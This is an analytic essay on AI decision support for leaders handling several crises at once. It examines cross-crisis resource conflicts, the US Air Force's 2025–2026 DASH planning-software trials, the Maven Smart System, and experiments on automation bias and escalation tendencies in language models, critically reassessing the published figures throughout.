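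A useful trial would give crisis staff the same reports with and without a summary, then record the time they took, the facts they missed, how confident they felt and which sources they opened. Confidence is worth measuring because it can rise without any gain in accuracy, as it did among readers of Oskamp's patient history. The trial should also include several crises at once, since some facts matter only in combination.

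### Three pages and three aircraft

Suppose a prime minister receives three pages on a Monday evening, each about a different crisis, and the air force has three large transport aircraft ready to fly.

| Crisis | On the page | In the full reports |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake abroad | A field hospital leaves on Wednesday | It needs two transport aircraft from Wednesday to Friday |
| Fighting in a country where 600 citizens live | A plan is ready to bring them home if the ferries stop | It needs two transport aircraft from Thursday |
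| Cyberattack on hospitals at home | Engineers are restoring the systems | It needs no aircraft |

Every page is accurate, and the prime minister approves both plans. When the ferries stop on Thursday, the two responses need four aircraft, but there are only three, and two of those are with the field hospital. It would have been easier on Monday to delay the hospital, borrow an aircraft from an ally or start the evacuation early.

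The omission would barely lower the score under a method like the one in CrisisFACTS. If each set of reports contained 30 useful facts and two of the three pages each left out one line about aircraft, the pages together would cover 88 of 90 facts, or 98 percent. Including both lines would raise the score to 100 percent, but the prime minister would still have to connect them. A list of facts from each crisis would not include the conflict, because no report mentions it and it appears only when someone compares the two plans.

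A person writing one of these pages would probably have left out the aircraft too. The omission comes from summarizing each crisis separately, so a more accurate model wouldn't prevent it. Similarly, in the Prague exercise, the crises in Europe and around Taiwan competed for air defenses.

### Would a joint summary help?

A single summary of all three crises could help, but the software has to make it from the full reports. A summary made from the three finished pages would miss the aircraft, which those pages leave out. Decostanzi and colleagues' system has a similar weakness even with one crisis, because its executive summary draws only on passages the system used to answer its earlier questions.

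Even then, the two lines about aircraft would compete with 88 other facts for space on one page. The software would also have to recognize that "heavy airlift" in one report and "two transports" in another refer to the same small fleet. It would also need the total number of aircraft, three, which perhaps neither team wrote down.

A current language model given all the reports and a list of available aircraft could probably find the conflict if someone asked which plans depend on the same resources. CrisisFACTS, Kumar, and Decostanzi and colleagues did not test this, because each of their summaries covered one disaster. A model asked only for a summary could also write a good one without comparing the plans.

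A more dependable method is to keep a separate list of what each plan needs and when.

| Transport aircraft | Earthquake | Evacuation | Total | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Thursday | 2 | 2, if the ferries stop | 4 | 3 |

Software can extract these numbers from the reports and add them up, and the leader needs to see only the rows where the total exceeds the supply. The method also works well with more crises. Six crises form 15 pairs that could conflict, but the list still has only one total per resource per day.

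The list handles contingency plans poorly. If it counts everything that any team might need, the air force will look overbooked most of the time, and officials will learn to ignore the warnings. If it counts only firm bookings, it will miss this conflict, because the evacuation depends on the ferries. Labeling each need as firm or conditional, and noting what would trigger the conditional ones, should help.

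The list also can't include an assumption that nobody wrote down. A team that has always received aircraft on request may not think to mention that it is counting on them. Pak and Mostafavi (2025), in *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience*, argue that agencies should keep their own data but share timely updates, so that each can see how its work affects the others. They don't test the idea, and shared data would still lack whatever the teams took for granted. Staff can find some of these assumptions by asking each team daily what it needs that somebody else controls.

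They can also show both plans to the officer who schedules the aircraft. That officer may not be following either crisis, but would see on Monday that the two plans together could require four aircraft on Thursday, when only three are available.

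## Air Force trials of machine-made plans, 2025

Once someone notices that two plans need the same aircraft, a leader still has to decide what to do. A planning tool would propose courses of action, such as sending the field hospital a day later. In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), with software that does this for combat operations.

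Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, tried the software. They work well below the level of a general but, like a general, face many demands at once. "We get so many taskings at once," one of them said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

### Three linked decisions

Since 2022 the Air Force has had a model of command that divides the work into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each DASH experiment covered one of those 13 decisions. If a radar picks up an unknown ship, for example, someone must first work out what could and should be done about it, such as attacking, rescuing or refueling it. If it should be attacked, the next decision is which weapon to use.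 Someone then has to build the full plan, including routes, tankers, surveillance aircraft and timing.

For each trial, software developers spent two weeks in Las Vegas, watching battle managers work and writing programs to help them. The table combines the Air Force's published results.

| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to do about an object | Which weapon to use on a target | The full course of action |
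| Software teams | Four from industry, one from the Air Force | Six from industry, one from the Air Force | Six from industry, one from the Air Force |
| Operators | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Speed | Decisions seven times as fast | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Plans up to 90 percent faster |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure |
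| Quality | Errors similar to people's | Errors similar to people's | Best software 97 percent viable, people 48 percent |

In the first experiment, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Everyone therefore had some practice before using the software. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times as fast, but it could explain part of the gain.

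In that experiment, the software responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as people did alone. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported this as a doubling of the number that people could address, but the colonel who announced the result credited the machines. The result is not direct evidence that people can follow more crises at once, because a program can answer more questions without its operator understanding more situations.

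In the second experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. About 70 percent of one program's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force thought a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

### When the clock stops

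Air Force officials gave very different figures for the speed of the software in DASH 2. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the experiment, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. By his figures, the software finished its set of plans 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the speed per plan, which is 400 times faster.

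Most of these figures measure the time only until the software produces its answer, before a person has read it. The sevenfold gain in DASH 1, however, was in the combined decision time of people and software. A trial in May 2026, which joined the three decisions into one process, produced a similar figure. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the software.

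The gain was about five- to sevenfold when the measurement included the people, and 16- to 400-fold when it covered only the machine. The tasks differed, and the captain's figure is one user's account after an extra week of practice. Ohlund said analysis of the data was continuing, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. But it makes sense that the human part of the work would limit the total gain. If people spend two minutes checking and choosing, cutting the machine's time from eight seconds to one barely shortens the whole process.

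### The best program and the typical crew

The third experiment produced the result most favorable to the software. People typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and the best program scored 97 percent.

That compares the winner of a contest with an ordinary result. The Air Force has not published the scores of the other programs or of the best human crew. The winner's score probably also reflects some luck. If seven equally good programs each wrote 20 plans, and every plan had an 85 percent chance of being viable, the highest of the seven scores would average about 95 percent. The Air Force could reasonably buy only the best program, but it would need to retest it on new problems to learn its true score.

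The Air Force also hasn't published the number of plans, which affects how much of the result could be luck. If the percentages are simple shares of plans, the judges must have graded at least 29 plans from the best program and at least 21 from people to get those rounded figures. But these plans could be many answers to a few problems. A program that happened to suit four problems out of five would then look excellent, even if the judges graded hundreds of plans.

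In its account, the Air Force doesn't identify the judges, define a viable plan or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software. There seems to be no full public report. A judge might reject a plan because it would fail or because it broke a rule in the briefing documents, and software with those documents in memory would have a large advantage in following the rules.

Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The operators had an hour for problems that involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare, although most had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators, whom the organizers deliberately put under stress, often forgot or misremembered parts of a 20-page briefing.

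The software had the same 20 pages, but the company with the best program had first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something its algorithm could use. The 97 percent therefore reflects both the program and its developers' preparation. In a real crisis, information arrives from many offices in many forms, and some of it is wrong.

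The conditions were partly fair to people, though, because leaders and their staffs also face unfamiliar problems in a hurry and forget things. A tool that can draw on every page of a briefing would help them even if it turned out to have only a small advantage over an experienced crew on a familiar task. Ohlund said that none of the programs was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps needed to produce a plan people can carry out.

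An older Army experiment made a cleaner but very small comparison. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels who did the same tasks, one by hand and the other with planning software. The experimenters tested whether such software would make officers' planning formulaic, and found no evidence that it did. With only one team using each method, they could not separate the effect of the software from differences between the officers.

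### An infrared weapon in cloudy weather

Ohlund also reported that his team had seen no hallucinations (incorrect or irrelevant AI output) in DASH 3. A few months earlier, Claude had said that some plans from DASH 2 were not completely viable. He gave the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said two weeks was too short to build in all the checks.

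Both statements can be true, because they concern different experiments and probably different kinds of mistake. If every incorrect output counted as a hallucination, even the best program in DASH 3 would have had some, since 3 percent of its plans failed. Ohlund presumably meant that no program invented a missile or an airfield. The infrared weapon in Claude's example was real, and the mistake was leaving out the weather.

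It is unclear whether DASH 3 gave the software much chance to repeat that mistake. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, such as by declaring an airfield closed. Handling a declared closure is easier for a program than working out that cloud will hide a target from a sensor. Ohlund said that weather was not a primary focus, but in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the trials, described it as an important part of the experiment.

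Finding no hallucinations is also stronger evidence when people have examined more outputs. If they carefully read 200 plans chosen at random and found nothing invented, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 90 plans in a batch of 6,000.

Mistakes like the infrared weapon are harder to catch than an invented missile, because the plan looks professional and most of it is right. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Somebody still has to find the other 20 percent, which takes skill and time.

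### Nearly 17 hours of reading

One program wrote 6,000 options in an hour. At ten seconds per option, one person would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to read them all, so keeping up with the program would take 17 people reading continuously.

The program produced about 300 options for each problem, which would take 50 minutes to read. By Claude's account, a crew without software could write three plans of its own in 16 minutes. A crew that tried to read every option would therefore be slower than one working without the program.

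Ten seconds might be enough to reject an attack on the wrong target, but comparing the weapon's sensor with the weather forecast takes longer. The table shows how the work changes if a person reads only the software's highest-ranked options for each of the 20 problems.

| Options read per problem | Total | Time at 10 seconds each | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 6,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 200 hours |
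| Top ten | 200 | 33 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Top three | 60 | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Top one | 20 | 3 minutes | 40 minutes |

Even with three options per problem, a careful reader would need two hours to get through the problems that arrive in one hour. One person can keep up only by reading quickly or by seeing a single recommendation for each problem, with no alternatives to choose from.

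Software can create more mistakes to catch than people do, even at the same error rate, because it writes more options. If 30 percent of options are wrong, a crew that writes three will make about one mistake, while a program that writes 300 will make about 90. Shortening the list removes most of these mistakes, but the ones that remain may well be the most convincing.

A shortlist can also contain the same mistake several times. If a program is right 70 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, at least one of three options will be good in 97 percent of cases. But a program that doesn't account for cloud cover will make that mistake in all three. Three plans from the same program therefore protect a commander against error much less than plans from three officers with different experience.

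### What the filter chooses

The programs in DASH 2 filtered their recommendations, ranking them by the commander's intent (a short statement of what an operation should achieve) and by how the situation was changing. Operators chose from the ranked list, and the software often gave reasons for the order. Ranking makes thousands of options manageable, but if operators see only the top three of 300 options for each problem, whoever wrote the ranking rule has made part of the decision by excluding the other 297.

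If an enemy missile launcher stands next to a village, the software could propose bombing it now, waiting until it moves away from the houses, or jamming its communications without bombing it. A rule that ranks options by the chance of destroying the launcher would put bombing in the top three places, each time with a different aircraft, so the commander would really have only one choice. The rule might still follow the commander's intent exactly, if the commander wrote "destroy launchers quickly" before anyone knew about the village.

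Human staffs also filter options, since a general who receives three plans from a planning officer doesn't see the ones the officer dropped or never thought of. Software can help. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance plane when he needed to investigate something, but that a satellite might be better because it would put no crew in danger. He considered this kind of program useful because it could suggest options he would have missed.

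But a general can ask the officer what other options were considered, and a second officer may have different habits. If every headquarters used the same ranking rule, they would all leave out the same kinds of option. A sensible shortlist would therefore include different kinds of option, along with the best one the rule rejected and the reason. It would also help to let the commander change the priorities and see which options move up. Reviewing all this takes the commander longer than reading a single recommendation, so it is best kept for decisions that are hard to reverse.

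Ohlund expects software to take on more of this work. He told SIGNAL Media that in a more advanced arrangement, computers would do the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" and people would make some final decisions. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command software, prefers to start with narrow uses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, because people who already have a good idea of what the answer should look like can notice when the software gets it wrong. That argument is persuasive, but it suggests that the tools are less safe for people who don't know what answer to expect and so need more help.

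With several crises, the software also has to choose between combinations of options. Three options for each of 20 problems can combine in about 3.5 billion ways, and many of those will need the same tanker for two problems at once. No leader could compare them all, so a program would have to do it, and it would need a rule for which problem takes priority. The published results of DASH don't show how many of the 6,000 solutions could have been carried out together.

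### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Air Force programs were experimental, but the US military already uses a large AI system in its headquarters. The Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites and other sensors, marks possible targets in images, and sends each proposed strike to the people who must approve it.

The best-known claim about Maven's effect on staffing comes from Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, compared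 with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

The study gives no source for the comparison and doesn't define the performance that the two cells shared. Probasco was studying how the military and its contractors had built the system, and her team had interviewed many of the people involved. An exercise is also easier to staff than a war, which goes on day and night for weeks. The companies that maintain the software or the agencies that supply the images may now do some of the work of the 2,000. And 20 years of better satellites and networks would have saved staff even without AI. Maven probably does greatly reduce the number of people needed for targeting, but the ratio of 100 to one is a poor estimate of the reduction.

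The study also mentions that Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. A single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

### Maven in headquarters in 2026

Use of Maven has grown quickly since then. The Pentagon decided to make it a formal program of record, which gives it a more permanent place in military planning and budgets, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine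 Corps widened access from 1 October.

Much of the reported benefit is in office work. An intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division has built its own tools in Maven to combine records of people, equipment and property, and its leaders told DefenseScoop that these tools reduce staff work. The division has to be ready to deploy anywhere within 18 hours, so it helps to know quickly who and what is available. The Marines have added an AI tool for operational reports, which officials hope will solve the problem of having plenty of data but little useful information (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*).

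The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This consolidation could pass Simon's test, since an officer with one screen instead of eight has fewer places to look and fewer contradictions to sort out. But one fault or wrong entry can also affect everyone who depends on the system.

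These reports are good evidence that headquarters use the software and that officials like it. But the number of users doesn't show whether commanders make better decisions, and people who have championed a system tend to judge it leniently.

### Faster staff and the same commander

Saving staff time doesn't necessarily let a commander follow more crises, and can leave the commander able to follow fewer. Suppose ten teams each send a general one proposal an hour, and each decision takes five minutes. The general is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. If software lets each team send six proposals an hour, the general receives five hours of decisions every hour, and most of the proposals wait in a queue.

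This could well happen with the software in DASH, because battle managers often can't act on the best option themselves. In Henley's account of the May 2026 trial, Ohlund said they have no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace, so they prepare the options for a general. He wants software to give the right commander the best "menu of decisions" faster than ever. That helps a general who is waiting for a menu, but one who already has too many needs someone to settle more of the questions at a lower level of command, or to combine ten requests into one.

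Faster plans could still help a busy leader. A leader who has to wait 19 minutes for a plan will probably turn to another crisis and have to remember the first one on returning. If the plan takes less than a minute, the leader can question it and decide while the facts are still fresh. In terms of fan-out, this would shorten each interaction. The saving would be greatest for someone who moves between very different crises, though none of the DASH results measured it.

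The 20 problems in DASH 2 are also a poor substitute for 20 crises, because they arose in the same simulated war, concerned the same type of decision, and came with a commander's intent to guide the operators. A leader facing a flood, a bank run and a hostage crisis has no such guide, and has to understand each one well enough to notice when a plan depends on something that is no longer true.

The Air Force has begun to study how the software affects its users. In another DASH trial in July 2026, researchers studied operators' workload as well as their speed. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, who led the research laboratory's part in the trial, as saying that good teamwork between people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". Henley gives no figures. Even if the finding holds up, it concerns battle managers,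 who may use their spare attention to send the general more proposals.

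## When the advice is wrong: experiments on relying on AI

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report prepared using AI circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military quickly began making plans in response (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Ynet's summary of the story, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), says American forces came close to raiding the ship.

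In this case the mistake was discovered in time. A single near miss can't show how often that happens, but researchers can measure it in an experiment because they decide when the advice is wrong.

### Bad advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software never raised. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also discusses the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should have taken. Many of the Copenhagen dispatchers who ignored correct alerts made that mistake.

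Following several crises at once could plausibly make both errors of automation bias more common, because checking a tool's advice takes attention that the tool was supposed to save. Suppose an official has an hour a day to check a tool's work. Checking twelve recommendations at three minutes each takes 36 minutes, which leaves 24 minutes for reading reports that the tool didn't flag. Then a second crisis doubles the recommendations to 24 and takes half of the official's hour. The official can now check only ten recommendations, has to accept or reject the other 14 unread, and has no time for unflagged reports. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, an official who accepts those 14 will act on at least one wrong recommendation about every second day.

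More reliable software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is reasonable behavior, since checking something that is nearly always right seems like a waste of time, but it makes people less likely to catch the rare mistake.

Most experiments test only errors of commission, because it is easy to give someone a wrong answer and see what happens. Testing for omission means giving people a tool that fails to flag a problem, and enough other work that they might miss it themselves. The drone operators who had automated firing and overlooked aircraft that needed rerouting were closer to this situation than anyone in the experiments below.

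### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Psychologists have a set of short questions that lead many people to the same wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the answer that comes to mind is ten.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven questions of this type. Most participants could consult ChatGPT, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ignore the assistant, and they typed in their own final answers.

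The paper reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, consistent with the summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026). Secondary accounts also report that people followed faulty answers about 80 percent of the time. That figure, 79.8 percent in the paper, comes from the first experiment and covers only the questions on which people chose to consult the assistant. They consulted it on about half of the questions where it would give a wrong answer, so they followed wrong advice on about 42 percent of all such questions. Across all three experiments, people who received a wrong answer adopted it 73.2 percent of the time.

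The table shows how many questions people answered correctly. The last two columns include everyone who had access to the assistant, whether or not they used it.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant gives right answer | Assistant gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 percent | 71.0 percent | 31.5 percent |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 percent | 68.5 percent | 30.7 percent |
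| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2 percent | 81.0 percent | 45.5 percent |

The assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access to it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who were given more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after every question, people were about as sure of themselves when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. If a minister feels more certain after consulting such a tool, that is therefore little evidence that the tool was correct.

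Shaw and Nave call the behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. But they counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender, even though some people may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. The test was also unusually hard, because the assistant offered the same mistake that people were already inclined to make. An official with 20 years' experience of floods would probably be quicker to notice bad advice about a flood.

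### What a countdown and a bonus changed

The second experiment is the most relevant to overload. About half of its 485 participants had 30 seconds for each question, and the rest had no limit. On a question without the assistant, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 percent when the assistant was right, and from 20.4 to 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which accounts for some of these drops.

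It is less clear that time pressure made people trust the assistant more. People with a countdown consulted it slightly less often than those without one, and followed its wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent. A pooled analysis of all three experiments found more surrender under time pressure, but the result was barely statistically significant. Time pressure more clearly affected people who doubted the assistant. With the countdown, only 6.2 percent of those who received a wrong answer both rejected it and found the right one. A leader in a hurry may sense that a recommendation is bad but not have time to think of a better one.

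In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, about twice as often as the other participants, and became more willing to follow right advice. This suggests that they became better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious.

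Wrong answers still lowered scores considerably. People with the bonus and feedback scored 64.2 percent alone and 45.5 percent when the assistant was wrong, a loss of nearly 19 points, compared with about 12 points for the others. Even so, they did better than the others in every condition. The experiment always combined the bonus with feedback, so it can't show which of the two helped. If it was mainly the feedback, leaders would benefit much less, because a prime minister may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, and may never find out.

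### Aircraft and nine thousand members of the public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to about 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The study appeared in a journal in 2024.

Each participant looked at a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings. Most of the time, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

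People with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. The researchers combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. The chance that people changed their answer after advice from the AI was about 20 percent for those with the lowest scores, 25 percent for those with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. The researchers attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI know what it can do but not where it fails.

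The pattern is believable, and a minister who has used a chatbot for a few months might well be near the top of the curve. But the differences are small, and only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the right-hand end of the curve is weak evidence about real experts. The advice was also often correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and the results mostly measure participants' willingness to take advice.

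Skill seems to offer some protection. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers about 18 percent of the time after advice from the AI, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right. People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. The greater load may have increased their reliance on the AI, but the harder rounds always came last, when people may also have been tired.

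### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

The cadets were less likely than the public to follow bad advice from the AI. In the easier rounds, where they could check the picture, they switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In the researchers' model, the chance of following wrong advice was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

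The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The young members of the public made almost no distinction between the two. In a real control room, the Swedish dispatchers who saw a color showing the software's confidence also made almost no distinction between confidence levels.

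The researchers think the AI training cadets receive at West Point may explain the difference. Timing could also explain it, because the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took part three years later. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing the aircraft, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public, although the statistical analysis adjusts for this.

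A second headline result, that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, is probably misleading. It is supposed to cover only cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but it seems to include many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The paper counts 516 cases, which is close to the expected number of easier rounds with any AI advice at all. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of every nine rounds, that number would be about 524. The result for wrong advice doesn't have this problem, since nobody could switch to a wrong answer without having started with the right one.

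### Factory managers with more to look at

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with people further into their careers than the cadets. The 134 participants were managers in manufacturing and similar industries, and more than four in five were in middle or upper management. Half of the experiment is about a conventional dashboard of charts and filters, and the other half is about a chatbot, again based on GPT-4o, that could look up the same data.

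Each manager used one of the two to complete three tasks with a year of simulated factory records. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The harder tasks required more facts and more comparisons between them, so the load came from one complicated problem rather than several separate ones.

| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
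|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93 percent | 86 percent | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87 percent | 83 percent | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47 percent | 50 percent | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Chatbot users were clearly faster than dashboard users on the easiest task and probably a little more accurate. On the other two tasks, the differences in speed and accuracy could easily be due to chance. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many facts in view, while someone using a chatbot has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users may also have caught up because they had learned where things were.

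Managers with the chatbot reported less mental effort than the dashboard group on all three tasks, though the difference on the hardest task was less than half as large as on the easiest. On the hardest task, however, they were no more accurate, and both groups scored only about half. A tool can make a difficult decision feel easier without improving it, so any study of officers' workload, like the one the Air Force began in July 2026, also needs to measure how good their decisions were.

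The managers said they were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could check its answer with another tool. That preference is sensible, but a leader with ten minutes to handle three crises may not have time to check.

### Advice that leans one way

These experiments used only questions with right answers, unlike most of the questions that reach a head of government. For those, general tendencies in a tool's advice matter as well as its errors.

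The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, helped develop a test of those inclinations, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). Researchers gave seven language models 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1 recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. Models also often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

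*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier study of simulated crises, likewise found that results varied with the model and the wording of its instructions. All these models are now old, so the rankings are no guide to current products. The more lasting lesson is that two governments could give the same facts to two reputable models and receive noticeably different advice.

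A lean toward escalation is not necessarily an error, because force is sometimes the right response. But it matters more when one leader uses the same model for several crises. Of three ambassadors, at least one will probably be more cautious than the others. A single model that slightly favors force could push the leader toward it in the Baltic, the Gulf and the Taiwan Strait in the same week. Each recommendation would look reasonable on its own, and nobody would notice the pattern without comparing all three.

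Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who edited a book with Hillary Clinton on crisis decisions, is more concerned about the leader's own inclinations. In her TIME essay *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), she worries that AI will amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

This could happen even if every statement the model made were true. Suppose a president believes that a rival is bluffing and asks for evidence of that. The model finds six accurate items, such as reports that troops have gone home on leave. A president who feared an attack could ask for evidence of one and receive six equally accurate items about fuel deliveries. Either president would become more certain without seeing the evidence for the opposite view.

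The experiments support part of this argument. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident even when the assistant was wrong, which fits the idea that its answers carry unearned authority. But the assistant's answers came from hidden instructions and did not depend on the participant's beliefs, so the experiment can't show that a tool reflects its user's assumptions. A direct test would be to give officials who disagree the same tool and files, then measure whether their views move closer together or further apart.

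Human advisers also tell leaders what they want to hear, and they have careers to protect. A president can at least ask a model to argue the opposite case, though a busy president might not remember to. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), an opinion piece by the strategy director Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, concerns an even earlier stage, when an organization defines its problem. Dobra-Kiel argues that when AI supplies a plausible description of the problem within minutes, the organization has less reason to ask whether it is the right one. The piece has no data on how often this happens, but it can happen without AI too. In February 2020 the British government saw the virus as a matter for the health department, and it held that view for too long.

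### Sixteen right answers in a row

Even the best current models sometimes give wrong answers to questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 of these questions, including how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try.

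The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer every variant in a group correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8 percent, and the best reached 92.4 percent.

If mistakes came at random, a model with 97 percent accuracy would get 16 answers right in a row only 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in particular questions. An official can easily expose an intermittent mistake by asking the same question several times, but needs a different source to expose one that the model makes every time.

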